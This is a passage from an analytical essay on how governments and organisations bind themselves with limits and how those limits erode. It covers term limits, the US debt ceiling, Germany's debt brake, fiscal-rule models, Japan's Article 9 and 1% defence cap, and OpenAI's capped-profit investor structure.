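Some presidents who got past the limit lost power soon afterward. Bolivian voters refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run for a fourth term, but the constitutional court allowed it. He resigned in November 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and a call from the army to step down. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term in 2020, and soldiers deposed him in 2021. In Niger, a coup removed Tandja in February 2010, within months of his extending his stay. A count that records only whether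 a president remained past his original end date will miss many of the consequences for him of trying to stay.

Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, argues that rewriting a constitution to escape a term limit makes the constitution less stable, which encourages further violations. However, the political scientist Andrea Cassani and a co-author note that term limits in Africa have held up increasingly well, even though most research has focused on violations.

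### The attempts nobody made

Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay in office but never tried, because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably exclude him, since they count only presidents who took formal action or some other concrete step. But Ghana's limit did restrain him, and the success rate for attempts to stay in office does not capture this kind of restraint.

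In a hypothetical group of 100 presidents at the end of their last term, 40 would like to stay. Fifteen of them expect to fail and keep quiet. The other 25 try, and 17 succeed. The recorded success rate is 68%, which makes the limit look weak, yet it stopped 23 of the 40 who wanted to stay. The compliance rate of 83% overstates the limit's effect, because it includes the 60 presidents who were happy to leave. Nobody knows the real figures, because presidents who expect to fail have good reason to say that they never wanted to stay.

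Rulers also have some say over which limits they face. A ruler strong enough to shape a constitution may accept a limit he expects to outlast or evade, while a weak one may have to accept a limit that binds. This makes comparisons between countries harder to interpret. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies reports a median score of 65 out of 100 on a widely used freedom index for African countries that uphold term limits, and 21 for those whose leaders have evaded them. Evasion probably makes a country less free, but leaders who can evade a limit tend to have already weakened the press, the courts and the opposition.

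In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau argue that many countries would do better to ban only consecutive terms, because a would-be authoritarian is more likely to leave if he can hope to return, and his rivals can gather strength while he is away. This is plausible, and a president could lose much of his influence over judges and generals during a few years out of office. But the milder limit is easier to obey partly because it restrains a president less. Díaz obeyed one in 1880 and Putin obeyed one in 2008. Both returned to office after four years, and each later removed the limit that would have forced him out again.

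## The US debt ceiling and Germany's debt brake

Elected governments also limit how much they may borrow, partly because they can spend the money now and leave later governments to repay it. The US Congress can relax its limit with an ordinary law. Germany's limit is in its constitution, and changing it takes two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The German limit held much better for over a decade, but in 2025 both countries loosened their limits to allow very large new debts.

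### A ceiling that follows the debt

The US debt ceiling caps the total the Treasury may owe to the public and to other parts of the federal government, such as its pension funds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* traces the first overall limit to 1917 and the general limit on federal debt to 1939.

The debt ceiling limits federal borrowing, which results from spending and tax laws that Congress passes separately. If Congress orders $7 trillion of spending in a year when taxes bring in $5 trillion, the Treasury has to borrow $2 trillion. If the ceiling leaves room for only $1 trillion, the Treasury can't obey the spending laws, the tax laws and the ceiling at once. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* explains that raising the ceiling lets the government pay for what Congress and presidents have already approved, without authorizing new spending.

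Congress has raised, extended or redefined the debt limit at least 80 times since 1960, or more than once a year on average. The Treasury lists 78 of these changes, 49 of them under Republican presidents, but its count predates a suspension in 2023 and an increase in 2025.

| Date | Debt limit | How Congress set it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | $16.7 trillion | Reset after a suspension |
| August 2021 | $28.4 trillion | Reset after a suspension |
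| December 2021 | $31.4 trillion | Increase of $2.5 trillion |
| January 2025 | $36.1 trillion | Reset after a suspension |
| July 2025 | $41.1 trillion | Increase of $5 trillion |

The 2013 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2013), and the December 2021 figure comes from its later report *The Debt Limit Since 2011*. Between May 2013 and July 2025, the limit rose by 146%, while the US economy grew by roughly 80% in dollar terms.

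A suspension is the purest form of a rising limit, because it removes the debt ceiling until a set date and then restores it at a level that covers whatever the government has borrowed in the meantime. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Debt and the Statutory Limit, March 2025* (2025) describes the latest case. Congress suspended the limit in June 2023, and for 19 months the government could borrow without a ceiling. The limit returned on January 2, 2025 at $36.1 trillion, the amount of debt outstanding the day before.

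The July 2025 increase in the debt ceiling was part of a tax and spending law that Republicans passed without any Democratic votes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, so Congress raised the limit in the same vote that increased its need to borrow. Fakti.bg's *The US national debt is $39.2 trillion, could reach $41.1 trillion* cites a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, which found that the debt under the limit had grown by $2.9 trillion since that increase, using up more than half of it.

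The US national debt had reached $40.8 trillion by late 2026, according to UNN's *The U.S. national debt has reached a record $40.8 trillion*. TASS's *US could reach debt limit by February 2027*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that after reaching the limit, the Treasury could keep paying its bills until about August through "extraordinary measures", such as pausing investments in certain government funds. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so President Trump, who wants to abolish the limit, may have to bargain with them unless Republicans raise it first.

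### What the standoffs bought

The ceiling is a unilateral limit for Congress as a whole, but not for either party when they share power. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Every Time Congress Raised the Debt Ceiling in the Last 45 Years* (2023) notes that raising it is fairly simple when one party holds both Congress and the White House. When control is divided, the party that opposes the president can demand concessions in exchange for its votes. Defenders value the ceiling because it makes Congress vote on the total debt, which ordinary budget laws don't require, and because it gives a party without the votes to cut spending a way to demand cuts.

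The bargaining depends on a threat that neither side wants to carry out. A party that caused a default would share the blame for the financial crisis that followed, so a flat threat to refuse is hard to believe. But both sides could hold out too long and cause a default by accident. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance".

In 2011 House Republicans refused to raise the debt ceiling until the day the Treasury expected to exhaust its borrowing authority. In return for raising it, they got ten years of caps on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets annually. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the delay raised federal borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion that year. Standard & Poor's also removed the country's top credit rating for the first time.

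Those caps restrained spending for a while. Discretionary spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.17 trillion in 2015, though the withdrawal from Iraq and the end of stimulus programmes explain some of the fall. Congress raised the caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. By 2019 spending was back to about $1.34 trillion, still less than in 2011 after inflation. The standoff led to several years of restraint on about a third of the budget, but the total debt kept rising.

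The 2023 agreement came two days before the Treasury expected to run short of money. In the weeks before it, some government debt due in early June yielded more than 7% because investors feared late payment. Fitch, another rating agency, downgraded the United States that August and cited the repeated standoffs. The agreement capped discretionary spending for two years, and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce deficits by $1.5 trillion over a decade. The July 2025 law added more than twice that amount to projected deficits.

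The debt ceiling is a poorly designed commitment device because Congress faces no penalty when it votes to overspend. If Congress later refuses to raise the ceiling, the government defaults, and its lenders are among the first to suffer. English lenders after 1688 could at least protect themselves by refusing new loans. The damage from a default also grows with the debt, so Congress finds it steadily harder to leave the ceiling alone, while raising it takes only a vote and whatever concessions the other party can extract.

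### Germany's constitutional limit

Germany adopted its debt brake in 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up its deficits. The rule limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. The structural deficit is adjusted for the business cycle, so the government may borrow more in a recession and less in a boom. The cap grows with the economy, as Japan's old cap on defence spending did, but not with the debt.

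The original rule banned all structural borrowing by the states from 2020 on. It also had an escape clause for natural disasters and emergencies beyond the government's control. A majority of all members of the Bundestag must vote to use the clause and adopt a plan to repay the money.

German public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to just under 60% in 2019. Low interest rates and steady growth caused much of the decline. Critics blame the debt brake for neglected railways and bridges. The government used its escape clause during the pandemic and the energy crisis.

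The debt brake faced a harder test when the government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund. The opposition Christian Democrats sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the transfer. Losing the money did lasting damage to the governing coalition, which broke up a year later when the finance minister refused to suspend the brake again. Breaking the limit had serious consequences in Germany because a court the government did not control could enforce it and a rival party had a strong incentive to sue.

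### The vote of March 2025

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrats' leader, won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. He then sought to loosen it, but the far-right AfD and the Left party together had won just over a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block a constitutional amendment. The AfD opposed more borrowing and the Left opposed rearmament. So Merz took the amendment to the outgoing Bundestag, which kept its full powers until the new one met on March 25. The Constitutional Court declined to stop the session. On March 18 the outgoing Bundestag approved the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, and the Bundesrat agreed three days later.

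Defence24's *Rearming on credit* attributes the loosening of Germany's debt brake to the military threat from Russia and doubts about American security guarantees. Defence and related security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts toward the limit. A separate fund may borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate projects, and the states may now run a small structural deficit. The Greens, whose votes Merz needed, obtained €100 billion of the fund for climate spending and a wider definition of security that includes aid to Ukraine.

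Germany aims to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence. At that level it could borrow 2.5% of GDP outside the limit every year, about seven times what the original rule allows for everything else. In November 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved €210.4 billion of new borrowing for 2027. *Germany set for near-record new borrowing in 2027 after difficult budget deal* (2026) notes that this is just below the record of €215.4 billion, set in 2021 during the pandemic. Reporter.gr reports that Germany's Stability Council, which coordinates federal and state budgets, expects public debt to reach 78.25% of GDP by 2030.

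The debt brake's earlier success made it easier for Germany to borrow more. German debt was only a little above 60% of GDP in 2024, while France's exceeded 110%, so lenders had little reason to worry about a sharp rise in borrowing. A country that has kept to a debt limit for ten years can borrow much more, so it has more to gain from breaking the limit.

### When a simple cap is best

Whether Germany's rule failed depends on how much room a good rule should leave for real needs. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this question for people tempted to spend their savings, then applied their answer to governments.

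In their model, citizens write the fiscal rule first. The government then learns how valuable public spending is that year, a number θ (theta) that nobody else can verify. Citizens judge the outcome by

θ × U(g) + W(c),

where g is public spending, c is what remains for private spending, and U and W measure the satisfaction from each. The government multiplies the first term by 1/β, where β is less than 1. It therefore wants to spend more than citizens do at every level of need, although it also responds to real changes in need. The citizens can't write a rule that allows extra spending only when the need is real. All they can do is decide in advance which budgets to permit.

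The paper finds that the best rule is a cap on spending with complete freedom below it, provided the probabilities of the different needs meet a certain condition. Suppose U is the natural logarithm, W(c) equals c, and β is 0.8, so the government always wants to spend 25% more than citizens would choose. If the amount citizens would choose is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 120, the best cap is 100.

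| Citizens' preferred spending | Government's preferred spending | Spending under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 75 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 120 | 150 | 100 |

Once the right amount is above 96, the government wants more than 120, which citizens would not choose even in the worst year, so there is no point in permitting a budget that large. The best cap is lower still, at 100. It binds whenever the right amount is between 80 and 120, and it equals the average of those amounts. In the worst year citizens get 20 less than they would like, but they accept this because a higher cap would permit more waste in ordinary years.

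The condition fails if the likelihood of a need drops steeply as the need grows. Citizens may then do better by also forbidding some middling budgets, because more governments will move down to the next permitted budget below than up to the one above. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov also corrected two of the original results and showed that the best rule sometimes involves deliberate waste, which makes exaggerating a need less attractive.

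### When the government can break the cap

Governments in that model can't exceed the cap. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) instead models a government that can borrow as much as it likes. Citizens can only threaten a penalty of limited size, which would hurt them too, as a rise in interest rates would.

Halac and Yared find that the best rule imposes no penalty on a government within the limit and the maximum penalty on one that exceeds it even slightly. The rule's exact form again depends on how likely the different needs are. If the maximum penalty is large enough, the best limit is the same as before. If it isn't, citizens can raise the limit until every government prefers to comply, or choose a tighter one and accept that a government in great need will break it.

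In the example, a government facing the greatest need would gain the equivalent of about 10.8 units of private spending by breaking the cap of 100, so a penalty of 11 would deter every government. If the largest possible penalty is 5, a government will break the cap whenever the right amount exceeds about 107. Citizens could prevent all breaches by raising the cap to about 115. This is better here because great needs are as common as moderate ones, and punishing governments for meeting them would cost too much. If great needs were rare, a tighter cap with an occasional punished breach could be better.

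A well-designed rule can therefore still be breached. Halac and Yared compare their rule to an escape clause that brings costly measures later, as Switzerland's debt brake does. However, someone has to impose the penalty. In a working-paper version, they consider rules with no outside enforcer, where the punishment for a breach is a period of overspending. Chile may be an example, since its government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration continued to ignore it.

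### Did the debt brake fail?

Germany clearly had a good reason to spend more on defence. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could verify a need, the rule could provide for it. A two-thirds vote is a rough substitute for verification, because the government must convince parties that don't share its priorities. In March 2025, the Christian Democrats wanted money for defence, the Social Democrats for infrastructure and the Greens for the climate, and the amendment paid for all three. That made the vote a weaker check than it looks, because a supermajority offers little protection against overspending if all its members can spend more.

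The form of the change is also hard to defend. The exemption for defence has no upper limit or end date, though it is much easier to justify than the fixed-size fund for infrastructure, which had decayed over decades and was hardly a sudden emergency. Germany could instead have used the existing escape clause, which requires a repayment plan. But the Bundestag would have had to renew it every year, and the court might not have accepted a lasting threat from Russia as an emergency.

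Germany's Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, warned in November 2026 that public debt could reach 98% of GDP by 2040. Defence spending above 1% of GDP is exempt from the debt brake, and the council wants that threshold to rise by a quarter of a percentage point each year from 2031, so that taxes or savings elsewhere gradually cover more of the spending. This would need another constitutional amendment. The two-thirds rule for amendments, which used to protect the limit, now makes the exemption hard to narrow, because the governing parties can't reach two thirds without the AfD or the Left, even if the Greens join them.

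The government also appointed a commission on reforming the brake. ntv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported in July that the commission's members could not agree and would give the finance minister three proposals. The coalition parties are divided too, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026).

Germany loosened its debt brake for a good reason, but by much more than that reason required. The brake still constrains the government. The coalition spent weeks haggling over taxes and welfare cuts to fit the 2027 budget within the limit, which it would hardly have done if it could have borrowed freely for everything.

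### How often governments stay within their limits

By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one numerical limit on debt, deficits, spending or revenue. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), finds that between 2004 and 2024 countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. Not all of these were violations, because some governments had lawfully suspended the rule and others had until a later year to meet it.

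Even before the pandemic, about 60% of advanced economies were over their debt limits and about 20% were over their deficit limits. A country that exceeds its deficit limit by a typical amount, about 1.9% of GDP, takes four to five years to return close to its usual position, and one that exceeds its debt limit takes more than ten.

Many governments have changed the rule instead. More than two thirds of countries with fiscal rules revised them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half of the countries loosened their targets. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to cut debt to 60% of GDP. A group of West African countries suspended its shared rules in April 2020 and has not formally restored them. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that two thirds of fiscal rules now have escape clauses, twice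 the share in 2000. Only about a third of countries have rules on what must happen after a breach.

Alonso and colleagues find that advanced economies with stronger rules, such as those with a firm legal basis and independent monitoring, exceed their deficit limits by less. The relationship isn't statistically significant in poorer countries. Fiscal caution may also lead to stronger rules, since governments that already intend to be careful have less to lose by adopting a strict rule.

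Lenders also impose some penalty on governments that break their limits. Halac and Yared cite an estimate that EU countries in breach of their limits pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more in interest than those in compliance. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the debt. But countries with weak finances are more likely to break the rules in the first place, which must explain part of the difference.

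The EU's official penalties have been much less reliable. Its members agreed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP and debt below 60%. Germany, which had been the strongest advocate of strict limits in the 1990s, exceeded the deficit limit in 2003, as did France. The other finance ministers suspended the procedure against both countries, and the EU loosened the rules in 2005. In 2016 the EU cancelled fines that Spain and Portugal were due to pay.

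Eleven EU members had deficits above 3% of GDP in 2025 and twelve had debts above 60%, according to Eurostat figures in Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). Yet the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness* found 12 of 17 draft budgets for 2026 compliant, including those of France and Italy. A government can be well over the 3% limit and still comply because, since a 2024 reform, the Commission has judged governments mainly by whether their spending growth stays within an agreed path. Sixteen countries may exceed that path to pay for defence. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reported that ten countries were under the EU's excessive deficit procedure and that the Commission considered nine of them to be doing enough.

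## Japan's limits on its armed forces

A government's promise to limit its army matters to other countries as well as to its own taxpayers. If a country is growing stronger, its neighbours must consider what it will demand once they can no longer resist, and they may prefer to fight before then. Japan has restrained its armed forces with an article of its constitution, which is very hard to amend, and with a spending cap that the cabinet could drop at a single meeting.

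### What a rising state can't promise

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states that share a stream of benefits worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. Either state can instead go to war, which destroys part of the benefits and gives the winner the rest permanently. Each state values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today.

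Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each state expects to get by fighting in year t. State 1 is weak now but rising. To keep state 2 from attacking, it must offer at least M₂(t). The most it can hand over this year is everything, which is 1. From next year on, nobody will believe that it would accept less than M₁(t+1), because it could get that much by fighting. Its best believable offer is therefore

1 + δ × [B − M₁(t+1)].

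State 2 attacks if M₂(t) is larger than this. Because 1 + δB equals B, the condition for war can be rearranged as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting toward state 1. The right side is the surplus that the states can divide if they stay at peace and that a war would waste.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10, and war destroys a fifth of it. State 1 has a 30% chance of winning this year and a 70% chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 2.4 to state 1 and 5.6 to state 2, which leaves a surplus of 2. Fighting next year will be worth 5.6 to state 1, or 5.04 discounted to today, so the shift is 2.64. State 2 attacks because the shift exceeds the surplus. State 1 would promise state 2 the 5.6 it needs to stay at peace, but can credibly offer only 4.96.

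The speed of the change matters as much as its size. State 1 could avoid war by making concessions if its chance of winning rose only to 60%, or if it rose to 70% in equal steps over four years. In the second case, it could offer its rival about 6.3 by giving up everything during the rise.

### Why the rising state doesn't stay weaker

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't solve this problem by limiting its own future strength. In the paper's basic model, states bargain over arms as well as territory, and war never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. If state 1 in the example gave up enough weapons to hold its chance of winning at 50%, state 2 would accept 5.6, and state 1 could keep as much as 4.4, compared with the 2.4 it would expect from war.

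The main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. It involved destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones.

Chadefaux also explains why such bargains can fail. Money and territory are valuable in themselves as well as sources of military power, so a rising state may have to give up too much of what it wants. China, for example, might not slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. Leaders may also face opposition at home. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, after his government signed another naval treaty, which many nationalists considered a betrayal. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty.

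In the basic model, the arms a state gives up stay given up until the next round of bargaining. This assumption is reasonable for a battleship, which takes years to replace, but less so for a promise to keep next year's military budget small, because the state still has the money and the factories. Such a promise reassures other countries only if the state would lose something by breaking it.

### An article and a cabinet decision

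American occupation officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution, which took effect in 1947. Article 9 renounces war and bars Japan from ever keeping an army, a navy, an air force or any other "war potential". An amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members of each house of parliament, and then of a majority of voters in a referendum. Japan has never amended any part of the constitution. Article 9 was hardly self-imposed at first, but Japan has been free to change it since the occupation ended in 1952.

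In November 1976 the cabinet of Prime Minister Miki Takeo decided that annual defence spending should not exceed 1% of gross national product (GNP, a measure of national income close to GDP). The wording, given in Sakai's critical study of Japanese military spending, *日本の軍事費* (1987), applied the cap only "for the time being" and described the 1% as a guide. According to *Japan’s Self-Imposed One Percent* (Wright), the head of the Defense Agency spent months getting "for the time being" added. The cabinet imposed the cap on itself unilaterally, and no law required it.

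Japan's leaders had several reasons for restraint. Chai (1997), in *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine*, traces the policy to Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for most of the first postwar decade, who wanted Japan to spend little on defence and rely on the United States. A low ceiling on defence spending also signalled that Japan did not intend to become a military power again. In 1984 The Christian Science Monitor's *Limit on defense troubles Japan* asked whether other countries, and the Japanese themselves, could rely on Japan's self-imposed limits.

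### One per cent of a growing economy

The cap rose in yen whenever the economy grew. Sakai's figures show how much room this gave the government.

| Fiscal year | 1% of GNP (¥ trillion) | Defence budget (¥ trillion) | Budget as a share of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1.93 | 1.69 | 0.88% |
| 1980 | 2.48 | 2.23 | 0.90% |
| 1983 | 2.82 | 2.75 | 0.98% |
| 1985 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 0.997% |
| 1987 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.004% |

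In ten years the ceiling rose by 82% and the budget more than doubled, though part of both increases was inflation. Sakai doubts that the cabinet meant the cap to restrain anything in 1976. Spending was then about 0.9% of GNP, and officials expected rapid growth to keep raising the ceiling. The cap began to restrain spending only in the 1980s, when growth slowed and the defence budget kept rising by 5% to 8% a year. A limit tied to GNP is tightest when growth is slow, so this one hardly constrained Japan while its power was growing fastest.

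Governments also had ways to make the defence budget look smaller. They left out veterans' pensions, which NATO countries count and which by Chai's figures came to as much as 0.6% of GDP around 1980. They also ordered weapons on credit. In 1986 Japan bought ten patrol aircraft for ¥107.5 billion and paid nothing that year, and by 1987 the bills due in later years equalled three quarters of the annual defence budget. In 1985 a pay rise for public employees would have pushed spending over the limit, but a routine revision of the national accounts raised the official GNP figure just in time.

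### A cap that outlived its repeal

Prime Minister Nakasone Yasuhiro wanted to remove the cap. In 1984 a panel he had appointed recommended removing it, arguing that the 1976 cabinet had expected faster economic growth. In late December 1986 his cabinet approved a defense budget of 1.004% of GNP, only ¥13.4 billion over the cap, and the following month it formally abolished the cap. Parliament still had to pass the budget, but Time noted that Nakasone's party held 305 of the 512 seats in the lower house.

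The new limit was a total of ¥18.4 trillion over five years, at 1985 prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Not Looking for Military Power, Officials Say in Defense of Budget* explains that this equalled the estimated cost of a build-up the government had already approved. The limit was therefore less strict than it sounds, even though a fixed sum, unlike a share of income, doesn't rise with the economy. The cabinet left its successors free to set a new total after the five years.

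The decision did not soon turn Japan into a major military power, although former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought it inevitably would. Spending stayed slightly above 1% of GDP for three years and then fell back. According to Wright, it remained at or below about 1% for most of the next three decades, even though Prime Minister Abe Shinzō told parliament in 2017 that no such limit existed. The initial budget for 2022 was ¥5.4 trillion, still a little under 1% of GDP.

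Habit and public opinion seem to have restrained spending more than the cabinet decision did. Chai treats the 1% figure as a focal point, a conspicuous number on which people base their expectations of one another. Any government that crossed it had to explain why, whereas a rise from 0.8% to 0.9% would have attracted little notice. Kurihara Yuko, who headed the Defense Agency in 1987, complained that people had forgotten the qualifications and that "one percent became a symbol of peace". He also said his party would lose the next election if it forced through a huge increase. A retired general who wanted at least 1.5% thought even 1.1% would be an accomplishment.

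It is hard to say how much governments would have spent without this pressure. The Cold War ended soon after the cap did, and Japan's economy then stagnated. Both gave them other reasons to spend less.

### New readings of Article 9

Article 9 has survived because governments have changed what it means in practice. In 1954 Japan created the Self-Defense Forces, which had about 240,000 members by 1987. Successive governments have argued that Article 9's ban on "war potential" allows the minimum force needed for self-defence. The Supreme Court has generally avoided ruling on whether the forces are constitutional, so governments have largely decided for themselves what the limit allows.

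For decades governments also held that Article 9 forbade collective self-defence, which means using force to help an ally when Japan itself is not under attack. Abe wanted to loosen this limit and first suggested making the constitution easier to amend, but he dropped the idea after meeting resistance. In 2013 he appointed a diplomat who favoured a new interpretation to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that advises the government on what the constitution permits. In July 2014 the cabinet decided that Japan could use force to help a close partner if an attack on that partner threatened Japan's survival. Parliament passed laws to implement the decision in 2015, despite large protests, and Abe's party kept winning national elections.

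The wording of Article 9 still had some effect. Abe had to limit collective self-defence to threats to Japan's survival, because a broader claim would have been harder to reconcile with the text. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* (2026) reports that the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in the present government, wants to amend the constitution to remove the remaining constraints. The party would have no reason to remove them if they had no effect.

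### From a ceiling to a target

The informal limit of 1% ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That December, the cabinet of Prime Minister Kishida Fumio replaced the maximum with a target of spending 2% of GDP on defence and related items by fiscal 2027. 石附 (2025) writes in *防衛費の GDP 比 3.5％時代は到来するのか* that Japan used the 1% limit to show the world it would not become a military power, and the 2% target to show its allies it would pay its share.

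Officials also changed how they counted defense spending. Under the old cap, they had left out items that other countries included. To reach 2%, they added the coast guard and some spending on research, infrastructure and cybersecurity. They also measured the total against 2022 GDP, so growth since then doesn't raise the target. *Japan Targets 2% Defense Spending*, an article on Nippon.com, gives an initial total for fiscal 2025 of ¥9.9 trillion, which was 1.8% of 2022 GDP but 1.6% of the GDP expected for fiscal 2025.

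Takaichi Sanae, who became prime minister in October 2025, moved the goal up two years and met it in fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026). The Finance Ministry's *令和８年度防衛関係予算のポイント* (2025) lists a core defence budget of ¥9.04 trillion for fiscal 2026, without the added items, which is two thirds more than in 2022. It includes ¥973 billion in contracts for missiles and other equipment to strike from beyond an enemy's range.

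The cabinet plans to replace the 2022 documents by the end of 2026. It is considering spending ¥56.3 trillion on defense over the five years from fiscal 2027, up from ¥43 trillion in the current plan, according to Global Times' *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending* (2026), which cites the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hegseth praises Seoul's 3.5 percent defense pledge* (2026) cites a Japanese report that the government may also adopt a target of 3% of GDP. The government would meet the target partly by counting eight more categories of spending, including the security of food and energy supplies.

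### The attempt to amend

Takaichi also wants to amend the constitution. In February 2026 her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, becoming the first party since the war to hold two thirds of it. But her coalition lacks even a majority in the upper house, where an amendment also needs two thirds. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that by November parliamentary commissions had made no notable progress toward drafting an amendment. Takaichi hopes to have a proposal "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027. One political scientist thinks supporters of revision could reach two thirds of the upper house in 2028, when half its seats are up for election.

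The coalition partners also disagree about what to change. The LDP would keep Article 9 as it is and add a clause that mentions the Self-Defense Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on war potential and establish a national defence force. Even if they agree and persuade enough of the opposition, they will still have to win a referendum. A 2025 poll found the public evenly split on revising Article 9.

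### Threats, allies and voters

A changed threat is the obvious explanation for the end of the 1% limit, but threats don't explain why Japan spent so little before. The timing in 2022 supports the link to a changed threat, and the Foreign Ministry's *National Defense Program Outline in and after FY1996* confirms that the 1976 defence policy had assumed no major change in the international situation. But Japan has always been close to China, Russia and the Korean peninsula, and in a 1994 poll that Chai cites, 85% of Japanese respondents thought at least one country threatened them militarily, compared with 43% of Americans in a similar poll. Only 6% of Japanese wanted to spend more on defence.

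American pressure has a different weakness as an explanation, because it has been nearly constant. The US Congress called for Japan to spend at least 3% of GNP on defence in the late 1980s, and in December 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still urging it to "pull its weight". This pressure helped Nakasone end the formal cap, but it can't explain why spending then stayed near 1% for so long. American protection must have made low spending easier, but Chai points out that other US allies spent far more under similar protection. In 1985, West Germany spent 3.2% of national income on defence and Britain spent 5.2%.

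Public opinion is a better explanation, since it helps explain both why spending stayed low after the cap's repeal and why it could rise after 2022. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, finds that voters now broadly support the build-up but don't share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. Public opinion helped the limits survive, but it is also partly a result of them, because through decades of argument over 1%, people came to treat that figure as the most a peaceful country should spend on defense. Public support is also much of what a cabinet risks losing if it breaks a limit that it can legally repeal at any time.

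Japan became one of the world's richest countries while keeping its military spending near 1% of national income, and it abandoned that level after three decades of slow growth. It did so mainly because other countries, especially China, were growing more powerful, and it therefore expected to gain more from stronger forces. This history does not fit the idea that limits break because the power they restrain grows.

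### The cheapest way out

Comparing Article 9 with the spending cap shows that the amendment procedure protected the article's text. The LDP has governed for most of the time since 1955 and has long wanted to revise the constitution, but it has never assembled the votes. It needed only a cabinet decision to abolish the spending cap. The comparison is imperfect because the two limits restrained different things and Article 9 also had deeper public support.

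When there are several ways to escape a limit, it is only as hard to undo as the easiest one that gets whoever set it what they want. For Abe, amending the constitution would have required two thirds of both houses and a referendum, while reinterpreting it required a cabinet decision, a sympathetic legal adviser and an ordinary majority in parliament. A strict amendment rule may even encourage reinterpretation by closing off the more transparent route. Independent courts could have made reinterpretation harder, just as Germany's constitutional court made it harder to get around the country's borrowing limit when it blocked the transfer of borrowing authority in 2023.

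Reinterpretation also makes a limit less reassuring to neighbours, who can't predict from the text what a later cabinet will permit. Sakaiya's subtitle describes amending Article 9 as a way to defend constitutionalism. This is a reasonable argument, because a rule that matched what Japan does might be harder to reinterpret. The LDP's proposal would do less than that, because it would keep the ban on "war potential" and add a clause recognizing the forces Japan has had since 1954.

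## OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set its own cap on what its investors could earn. The cap promised any excess to a charity, and American state officials can go to court to protect a charity's property. So OpenAI had to satisfy two of these officials before it removed the cap in 2025, whereas Japan's cabinet needed nobody's permission to drop its cap on defence spending.

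### A hundred times the money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they thought donors would give, so they created a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.

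OpenAI (2019) described a "capped-profit" company in which first-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore collect at most $1 billion. The stated goal was for most of the value OpenAI created, if it succeeded, to benefit everyone. The company expected success to bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe to investors and employees. The Windfall Clause rests on a similar idea, but its top rate is 50%, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would have received everything above the cap.

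Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower because these investors were taking less risk. According to deal documents described by Fortune (2023), Microsoft would invest a total of $13 billion and could make up to $92 billion, about seven times its investment.

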